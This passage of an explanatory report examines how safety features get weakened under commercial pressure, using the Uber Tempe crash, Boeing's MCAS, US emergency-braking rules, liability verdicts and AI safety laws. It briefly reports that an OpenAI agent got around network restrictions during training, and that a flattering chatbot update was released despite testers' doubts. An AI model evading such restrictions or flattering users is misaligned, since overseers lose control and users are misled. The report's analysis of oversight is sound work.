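Companies need to give individual rewards the same attention. The operator in the Tempe crash had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG based this award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria directly measured whether an operator watched the road. After the crash, an internal audit recommended changing operators' performance measures to encourage attentiveness.

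### Someone who can refuse

A company can block the approval step by giving a safety lead the power to stop a release. The lead should not report to the head of the product, because that person has a launch to deliver. At Uber's ATG, the head of operations had also served as safety manager, despite lacking experience in safety management. Uber replied that ATG had safety policies and procedures, though no formal safety plan (Beene and Levin, 2019, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*).

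A safety lead's power to refuse matters because companies can ignore advice. OpenAI released its over-flattering update despite its expert testers' doubts, and Boeing kept MCAS dependent on one sensor after an authorised representative had questioned the design. But a safety lead can be too cautious, since colleagues will blame the lead for an accident more readily than for a lost sale. One compromise is to let the chief executive overrule the lead, but only by giving the board written reasons.

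Safety leads also need to hear about problems. Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, sent his warning five days before the crash, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He told top executives that the software was dangerous and that ATG had not properly trained its operators. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reports that he also complained that near misses had not been properly investigated. He asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He left three days later, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019).

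Miller emailed his warning to the head of the division, other executives and lawyers, according to Fortune (2018). Besides reaching senior people, a useful channel gives someone the duty to answer by a deadline and to decide whether testing should continue in the meantime. Five days may be too short to investigate every complaint, but ATG could have grounded its cars while it investigated.

A warning channel also produces false alarms, and the threshold rule applies there too. Pausing a test fleet for a few days does far less harm than a death, so even a doubtful warning can justify a pause. Employees must also feel safe using the channel, unlike the Boeing representatives who worried about reporting undue pressure. Anonymity helps, though colleagues in a small team may guess who complained. Whistleblower laws protect only some employees.

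### What Uber changed after the crash

ATG stopped its road tests after the crash, audited itself and hired outside reviewers to examine its safety culture. The table compares its practices before the crash with those it had adopted by December 2018, when testing resumed, or reported later.

| | Before the crash | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Delayed for a second, and not used merely to soften a crash | No delay, and used to soften a crash |
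| Volvo's own braking | Off under computer control | On |
| Operators | One, driving for up to 10 hours | Two, with at most four hours each in the driver's seat |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Road tests | Up to 45 mph | One-mile loop, up to 25 mph |
| Safety staff | Head of operations doubled as safety manager | Separate department, independent of development and testing |
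| Warnings | Operators encouraged to report violations | Any employee can ask for testing to stop |

ATG shortened the braking delay while testing the effect, then removed it. It also let braking build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³ instead of 5. Suppose the car in Tempe had braked from the moment it recognised the emergency. With the old limit on build-up, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the new one, braking would have reached 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, and the impact speed would have been

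19.3 − 7 × (1.2 − 0.35/2) ≈ 12.1 m/s, or about 27 mph.

This uses the same simplifications as the earlier estimates, including a ceiling of 7 m/s².

Restoring the second operator did not put ATG at a disadvantage against every rival. Beene and Levin report that GM's Cruise already used two.

In a February 2020 letter to Congress, Uber (2020) said that it had set up an engineering team to introduce change management, formalised how staff requested and approved road tests, and introduced protection from retaliation for people who reported concerns. Uber was asking for favourable legislation at the time, so the letter is better evidence of which procedures it had adopted than of how well they worked.

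Uber's measures of progress changed least. Before the crash, Uber had commissioned the research organisation RAND to work on safety measures. RAND distinguished leading measures, such as how well a car obeys traffic laws, from lagging ones, such as collisions. Developers can track leading measures before anyone is hurt. In its 2018 safety report, Uber cited this work and called for "tractable, credible metrics", but did not fully develop its own, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018).

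The NTSB welcomed the reforms but made one recommendation to Uber, which was to finish building a safety management system. Such a system has four parts:

- safety policy, which sets out methods and responsibilities;
- risk management, which decides what protection a hazard needs;
- safety assurance, which checks that the protection works;
- safety promotion, which covers training and communication.

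ATG's old drug-testing policy shows why companies need assurance that their rules are followed. The policy required tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but ATG never tested the operator involved in the Tempe crash, either before or after it. The investigators found no evidence that drugs had impaired her.

ATG expected the full system to take until 2024. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving developer, so nobody can tell how Uber would have maintained the reforms through years of commercial pressure. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report* (2025) includes chapters on a safety management system, a safety advisory board and the reporting of safety measures.

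### Making the developer argue that a system is safe

A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the people who want to release a system to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. They have to revise the argument if they disable a feature it relies on. Without a safety case, an engineer who objects to a change may have to show that it is dangerous.

A safety case for the Tempe tests would have had to claim, roughly, that the operator would brake for a pedestrian if the software failed to. That claim would have needed evidence that operators watched the road, and the 18 phone violations would have counted against it. A reviewer could also have asked how the car would respond to people crossing outside a crosswalk, since ATG trained its operators to expect them.

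ATG had not finished a safety case when it returned to the road. Kenner said in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (June 2019) that the company was still developing one. Uber later published a framework that gives the structure of the argument, but it cannot show that a particular car is safe without the evidence.

Safety cases fail when their writers start by assuming the system is safe. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. Uber's letter describes a safety case as something that "convinces key stakeholders", which is a risky aim for the same reason. An independent reviewer should try to disprove a safety case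 before anyone relies on it.

### A request to switch off a noisy brake

Change control stops an engineer's proposal from taking effect before the right people have seen it. An email like the one from ATG's engineers would not be enough to put a change into effect. A company can enforce this by setting its software to block any change to the braking files until a second person approves it, even if the engineer calls the change a comfort adjustment.

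Suppose a product manager asks to switch off the emergency brake in 1,000 customers' cars for 90 days, until better software is ready. Together, the cars drive a million miles a month, and the brake performs as in the earlier examples. The manager cannot approve the request.

| Who signs | What they confirm | Data they need |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer responsible for the brake | The request describes the change accurately | Needless and correct stops, by location |
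| Head of testing | The replacement works | Staged emergencies and silent running |
| Leads of related safety features | Their features don't rely on the brake | List of dependencies |
| Safety lead, outside the product team | The remaining risk is acceptable | All of the above, and the expected harm to everyone |

Over three million miles, switching off the brake would avoid 3,000 needless stops, which together cause 3,000 units of harm. It would also remove 28.5 correct stops, which together prevent 28,500 units of harm, so the safety lead refuses to switch it off.

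However, 1,800 of the recorded needless stops happened under steel bridges, where the cars drive only 1% of their miles. The engineer proposes a narrower change, in which the brake acts under those bridges only if the camera confirms what the radar has detected. If emergencies are no more common under bridges than elsewhere, this change would add about 285 units of harm even if the camera never confirmed a real hazard, and it would prevent up to 1,800.

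That proviso matters because traffic may queue under a bridge. In this worst case, the change would do more harm than good if emergencies were more than six times as common under bridges. Before signing, the safety lead therefore asks for the number of emergencies recorded under bridges, a set of staged tests and a month of silent running.

The approval expires after 90 days, and the cars then return to the old setting even if the new software is late. It ends sooner if a car hits something under a bridge, the camera misses a staged obstacle, or emergencies under bridges prove more common than estimated. Extending it requires a new request with fresh data. The record includes the old and new settings, the evidence, the signatures and any objections.

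Change control can still become a formality. At Boeing, an authorised representative agreed to leave the sensor alert broken until 2020, so a second signature is not enough if the signer accepts a weak reason. Renewals can become automatic, and staff may label ordinary changes as urgent to avoid the process. One remedy for false urgency is to let a single engineer strengthen a safeguard immediately but always require a second approver to weaken it.

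### Safety staff at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic give their internal reviewers different powers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make a release harder to justify but cannot stop one by itself, because it only makes recommendations. The company's executives decide and can go against its advice, and the board can reverse their decision.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, which is formally a stronger position. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist understands the models well and is hard to ignore, but Kaplan also shares responsibility for making them more capable. His role therefore separates safety from development less clearly than ATG's reorganisation did.

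In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs continue. This would move the check from release to training. That same month, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training, which a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent. But the requirement can stop a training run only if the person who judges the safety case has the authority to stop it.

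### When the same pressure reaches the checkers

One objection is that a company under competitive pressure will weaken its internal checks along with its products. Safety staff depend on the company for their pay and may own its shares. Executives can replace a stubborn safety lead, move the team or rewrite the policy. In a Boeing survey of the representatives who checked the company's work for the FAA, many respondents perceived undue pressure.

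Adding reviewers may add little protection if they all face the same pressure. Suppose each of two reviewers would wrongly approve a dangerous change 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 4% of the time. If the same deadline sways them both, they could both approve it close to 20% of the time.

The objection is strongest when a chief executive knows the danger and is determined to go ahead, because few internal rules can prevent that. But many of the decisions described earlier were made without full knowledge of the danger. Boeing's chief project engineer said he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, and each department in Rasmussen's account saw only its own small saving. In such cases, a list of dependencies or a count of missed emergencies could change the decision without anyone having to defy the chief executive. Reducing false alarms also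 reduces the pressure to switch safety features off.

Written records can influence even a determined manager, because someone who overrules a safety lead in writing knows that a court or regulator may later read the reasons. That prospect may also tempt people not to write down their objections, so the records are more reliable when outsiders can require the company to keep them.

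## Safeguards from outside: law, liability, audits and agreements

Governments, courts, product testers and competitors can all change what a company gains by weakening a safety feature. In the two-firm example, disabling the brake brought in 10 of extra sales and cost 5 in accidents. A rule that binds both firms removes the extra sales, because neither can offer a smoother car by disabling the brake. Liability raises the accident cost above 5. Ratings help buyers see which car protects people less, so a firm that disables its brake may lose sales instead of gaining them. Audits and reporting duties make it more likely that someone notices a disabled brake. An agreement between the firms lets each keep its brake on without fearing that the other will disable its own.

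Most of these safeguards work only if someone outside the company finds out that a safety feature has been switched off or weakened. That is hardest when the company quietly changes a setting, for example by raising the feature's trigger threshold in a software update to its cars or chatbots.

### The US rule on emergency braking

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. About 90% of new vehicles already had some form of it. But carmakers had promised only systems that worked at low speeds, and most deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

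The standard requires a car to warn the driver and brake by itself for a vehicle ahead at any speed from about 6 to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian from about 6 to 45 mph. On a test track, it must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes, and at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness, when more than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen.

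Two further tests check for false alarms, as the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists them: driving over a steel plate of the kind that covers a trench, and passing between two stationary vehicles. The system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either test.

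Two tests cannot measure how often a car brakes for nothing. The car in the earlier examples, which has a false alarm every 1,000 miles, would pass both if it handled steel plates and parked cars well. The standard therefore limits misses much more strictly than false alarms. This is reasonable because customers already push makers to reduce false alarms. If a maker can't reduce complaints by accepting more misses, it has to improve detection.

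### No off switch

Carmakers asked NHTSA to let drivers turn off automatic emergency braking. Honda and the car dealers' association argued that banning off switches could lead to many more false alarms. The dealers cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their emergency braking. Several companies wanted the United Nations rule, which lets drivers switch the system off with at least two deliberate actions and requires it to come back on the next time the car starts.

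NHTSA refused. It accepted that false alarms cause complaints but did not think an off switch was the solution for carmakers whose systems performed poorly. The standard bans any control whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off, except in police vehicles. A car may still turn this braking off automatically when it would be dangerous, for instance while towing a trailer without brakes, but the car must then show the driver a warning light.

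These provisions deal better with a visible off switch than with a changed setting. Between 62 and 90 mph, the car must brake for a vehicle ahead, but no test requires it to avoid a collision, so a carmaker has more freedom to set a high threshold for braking at those speeds. US carmakers also certify their own vehicles, and the regulator tests only some of them. A later software update could weaken the automatic braking without anyone repeating the tests.

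A separate law forbids companies from knowingly disabling required safety equipment after a car is built. It names manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but not owners. Uber owned the Volvos it modified, so if the standard had applied in 2018, Uber might have argued that it could legally turn off City Safety in them. A regulator might have replied that Uber was acting as a manufacturer.

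### The industry's objections and the delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider FMVSS 127 in June 2024. NHTSA made small changes that November. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the result "disastrous" and predicted it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The group sued in January 2025, but the court paused the case while the new administration reviewed the standard, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

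On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the change as an extension, but it is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after publication. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

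NHTSA's main reason is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore to sell them. In 2024, NHTSA had reported that many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests, and it had expected most makers to need only better software.

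Land Line also reports some evidence of false braking, though it comes from heavy trucks, which the standard does not cover. Truckers complained that their brakes reacted to the shadows of overpasses. NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane.

In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of a road-safety coalition that includes insurers, opposes the delay. She points out that carmakers already had more than five years. She also finds the delay odd when the same government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

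NHTSA earlier estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and cost $354 million a year, or roughly $24 per vehicle if 15 million are sold annually. If those estimates are right, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths in the long run. The number would be lower if many makers met the standard early, or if cars rushed out to meet the 2029 deadline would have caused crashes by braking needlessly.

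A rule that applies to every company ends the competition to drop a safety feature, but it also gives rivals a shared reason to oppose the rule. No carmaker would lose customers to another by asking for more time to comply.

### Safety ratings and a voluntary promise

Safety ratings led carmakers to adopt automatic emergency braking long before the federal standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, tests cars and publishes the results. In 2016, IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to promise to fit the feature to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have done so.

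The promise set a low standard. A car qualified if its brakes slowed it by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass even if it still hit another car at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. Many current systems do much better, and IIHS partly credits its own harder tests, which added pedestrians in 2019, darkness later, and higher speeds in 2024.

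IIHS is assessing its own influence there, but NHTSA also found that ratings change which features carmakers install. NHTSA added emergency braking to its star ratings for the 2018 model year, and about 65% of new vehicles eventually met the tests. Earlier, about 70% of vehicles had stability control and rear cameras while those features counted only towards ratings. In each case, about a third of vehicles still lacked the feature or didn't meet the tests. The 2016 promise overlapped with the ratings for emergency braking, so the 65% can't be credited to ratings alone.

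NHTSA doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrian braking, because it protects someone other than the buyer. It still decided to add pedestrian braking to its star ratings from the 2026 model year, then postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025). Carmakers had complained that very few vehicles would qualify for the top rating, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. Their objection suggests they believed that the ratings influence buyers.

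Two episodes at Tesla show how testers respond when a carmaker changes a car they have already rated. In 2018 Consumer Reports criticised the Model 3's long stopping distance, and within days Tesla sent out an update that shortened it by nearly 20 feet. An update could just as easily have lengthened it after the test. In 2021, when Tesla stopped fitting radar to some cars, Consumer Reports and IIHS withdrew endorsements until they could test the new version. They knew about the change because Tesla had announced it. To catch an unannounced change, testers have to buy cars or borrow them from owners, and repeat their tests after major updates.

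### Who answered for the Tempe crash

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash. The terms are secret, so neither the public nor other developers know what the company paid.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not explain her legal reasoning in her letter, and she made the decision eight months before the NTSB published its full findings on the suppressed braking. She recommended further investigation of what the operator could have seen. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

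The operator at the wheel was therefore the only person convicted. Her distraction was the probable cause of the crash, but she had not chosen to delay the braking, remove the second operator or leave operators' attention largely unmonitored. The same person still headed Uber's self-driving division in December 2019, when the NTSB addressed its recommendation to him.

A civil claim does not need proof of a crime, and it can make the company pay for a miss. In the earlier example, the maker lost 20 for each missed emergency, although the full harm was 1,000. With a false alarm every 1,000 miles, it would keep the brake on only if each miss cost it more than

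5,000 / 9.5 ≈ 526.

Liability would have to make the maker bear, on average, a little over half of the full harm. If only one victim in ten won a claim, each successful claim would have to cost the maker about 5,260.

### A verdict against Tesla

Punitive damages, which courts can add to compensation, help make up for the claims that victims never bring or win. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The car, running on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, went through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

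The jury put the harm at $129 million and Tesla's share of the blame at 33%, which comes to about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount could still change.

Tesla would pay about $243 million, nearly 1.9 times the harm the jury found. If it faced the same penalty in 53% of comparable crashes, its average payment per crash would equal the full harm. But few such cases have produced similar verdicts, and Tesla has settled several.

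The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The NTSB had warned Tesla about this before the Key Largo crash. Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, told Congress in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that Tesla had replied that limits on where Autopilot could be used did not apply, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

Lawsuits can also uncover a quietly changed setting, because a court can order a company to hand over its software and records. But someone has to be hurt first, and the records have to survive. The Washington Post reported that an expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the Key Largo car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. Tesla denied hiding it.

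Even a large verdict or settlement falls on the company and its shareholders, who may not have known about the decision. Boeing's 2021 settlement over the 737 MAX came to $2.5 billion. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive during both crashes, had left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. He later paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors.

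Volkswagen is an exceptional case in which individuals were convicted. Its diesel cars ran their pollution controls fully only when the software recognised an official test. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the open road. American courts sent two employees to prison, and in 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud. Prosecutors had evidence of deliberate deception, but it is much harder to find anyone who knew enough to be guilty when separate teams each weaken a safeguard a little, as Rasmussen described.

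### What regulators did after Tempe

The NTSB can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules. NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to check whether each plan included adequate safeguards, such as monitoring the operator. It asked Arizona to require an application showing how a company would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

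NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge the information, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. Sumwalt had already criticised the agency for reacting to accidents instead of preventing them. He also noted that 21 states had no rules for such tests, and that having rules did not guarantee safety, since Arizona was among the 29 states that had them.

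NHTSA began requiring crash reports for self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems like Autopilot in 2021, but relaxed the requirement in 2025. It also proposed AV STEP, a broader voluntary programme that would have reviewed companies' safety practices. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Arizona's 2021 law requires a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement of compliance before a company runs cars without a driver, which is much less rigorous than expert review.

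The review the NTSB wanted might have caught Uber's switch to one operator, because an expert would have asked how the company kept that person attentive. It would have caught the one-second delay only if the form had included a question about emergency braking, or if Uber had been required to report later changes. Crash reports come too late to protect the first victim, but they could reveal weakened braking across a large fleet if someone compares the crash rate before and after each update.

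### The aviation law of 2020

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail. A company that knowingly withholds this information faces civil penalties. A supervisor who interferes with the employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf also faces a civil penalty, one of the few aimed at an individual manager.

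The law also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and led the FAA to require those manufacturers to have safety management systems. Of these outside safeguards, the duty of disclosure comes closest to covering cases where a company quietly changes a setting. Under that duty, Boeing would have had to tell the officials approving the pilots' manual, who knew only the weaker version of MCAS, that it had given the system more power. The duty still relies on the company to report honestly, but concealment is now an offence even if nobody has been hurt.

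Commercial pressure soon affected this law too. The law barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without the kind of fault display that Boeing had left out of the MAX. Boeing had not finished certifying two new versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in December 2022. In return, Boeing had to add other improvements, including a further check on the angle readings that had misled MCAS.

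### Laws on AI models

The laws on advanced AI models deal mainly with catastrophic risks. They require companies to describe their safeguards and follow them, but mostly let companies choose which safeguards to use.

| Law | Duty most relevant to a weakened safeguard | How a quiet change could escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Keep assessing and reducing serious risks, and report serious incidents | The company judges the change too small to matter |
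| California's SB 53 | Follow a published safety framework, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | The framework stays the same while a filter's threshold moves |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No incident has happened, or nobody has noticed one |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits | The company restores the setting before the audit |

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also promise to update their reports to regulators if something seriously undermines their case that a model is safe enough. Making a biology filter much looser would probably require an update, but a small change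 in its threshold might not.

Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer may not make materially misleading statements about how it follows its own framework, so a company that promised a certain filter and secretly removed it would break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The stricter duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, and any such company takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

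SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, who may be the people most likely to reveal a changed setting. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and inform directors every quarter. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about a flattering chatbot would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected breach of the law. One such law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

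An annual audit, as in Illinois, lets an outsider check what the company has published. But if a company changes a setting at a random time, the next audit will be six months away on average. An auditor who tests only the current model would also miss a filter that the company loosened in February and restored in November. To find that change, the auditor needs the complete record of changes and some way to confirm that nobody has edited the record.

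### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Outsiders who work inside a company could notice a change much sooner than an annual auditor. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could catch a raised threshold within days if they can see every change to a safety classifier and test it before release. They will have little advantage over an annual auditor if they see only finished models or reports prepared for them. They also need to be able to publish their concerns, and the company should not be able to replace them for doing so.

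Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

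An auditor chosen under the accord could find a weakened filter, but the company would face no legal penalty for that alone. However, authorities may treat a false claim to have kept a public promise as deception. The carmakers kept their voluntary promise on emergency braking, which specified a percentage, a test and a date. An equally precise promise about AI safeguards would specify the error rates a filter must achieve and who measures them.

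### What competition law allows

Rivals that agree not to switch off safety features may break competition law, which in the United States and the EU forbids agreements that unduly restrict competition. A safety purpose does not automatically make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful.

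Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, because companies have also used them to hold back protections. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement.

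An agreement on a minimum level of safety, which leaves each company free to do better, carries much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down AI development or delay releases, which limits what companies offer customers. The emergency-braking promise set a minimum and also had a regulator's support. Amodei asked for narrow exemptions because of the risk in agreeing to slow down. A law that imposes the same delay on everyone avoids this risk because the companies don't need to agree on anything. Each company can also decide on its own to wait, though a series of coordinated public hints could still look like an agreement.

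Competition law also makes agreements harder to check, because rivals that share details of their products and plans may be accused of collusion. An independent evaluator could inspect each company's settings in confidence and tell the others only whether it had kept to the agreed minimum. The others could then respond to an unannounced change within weeks.
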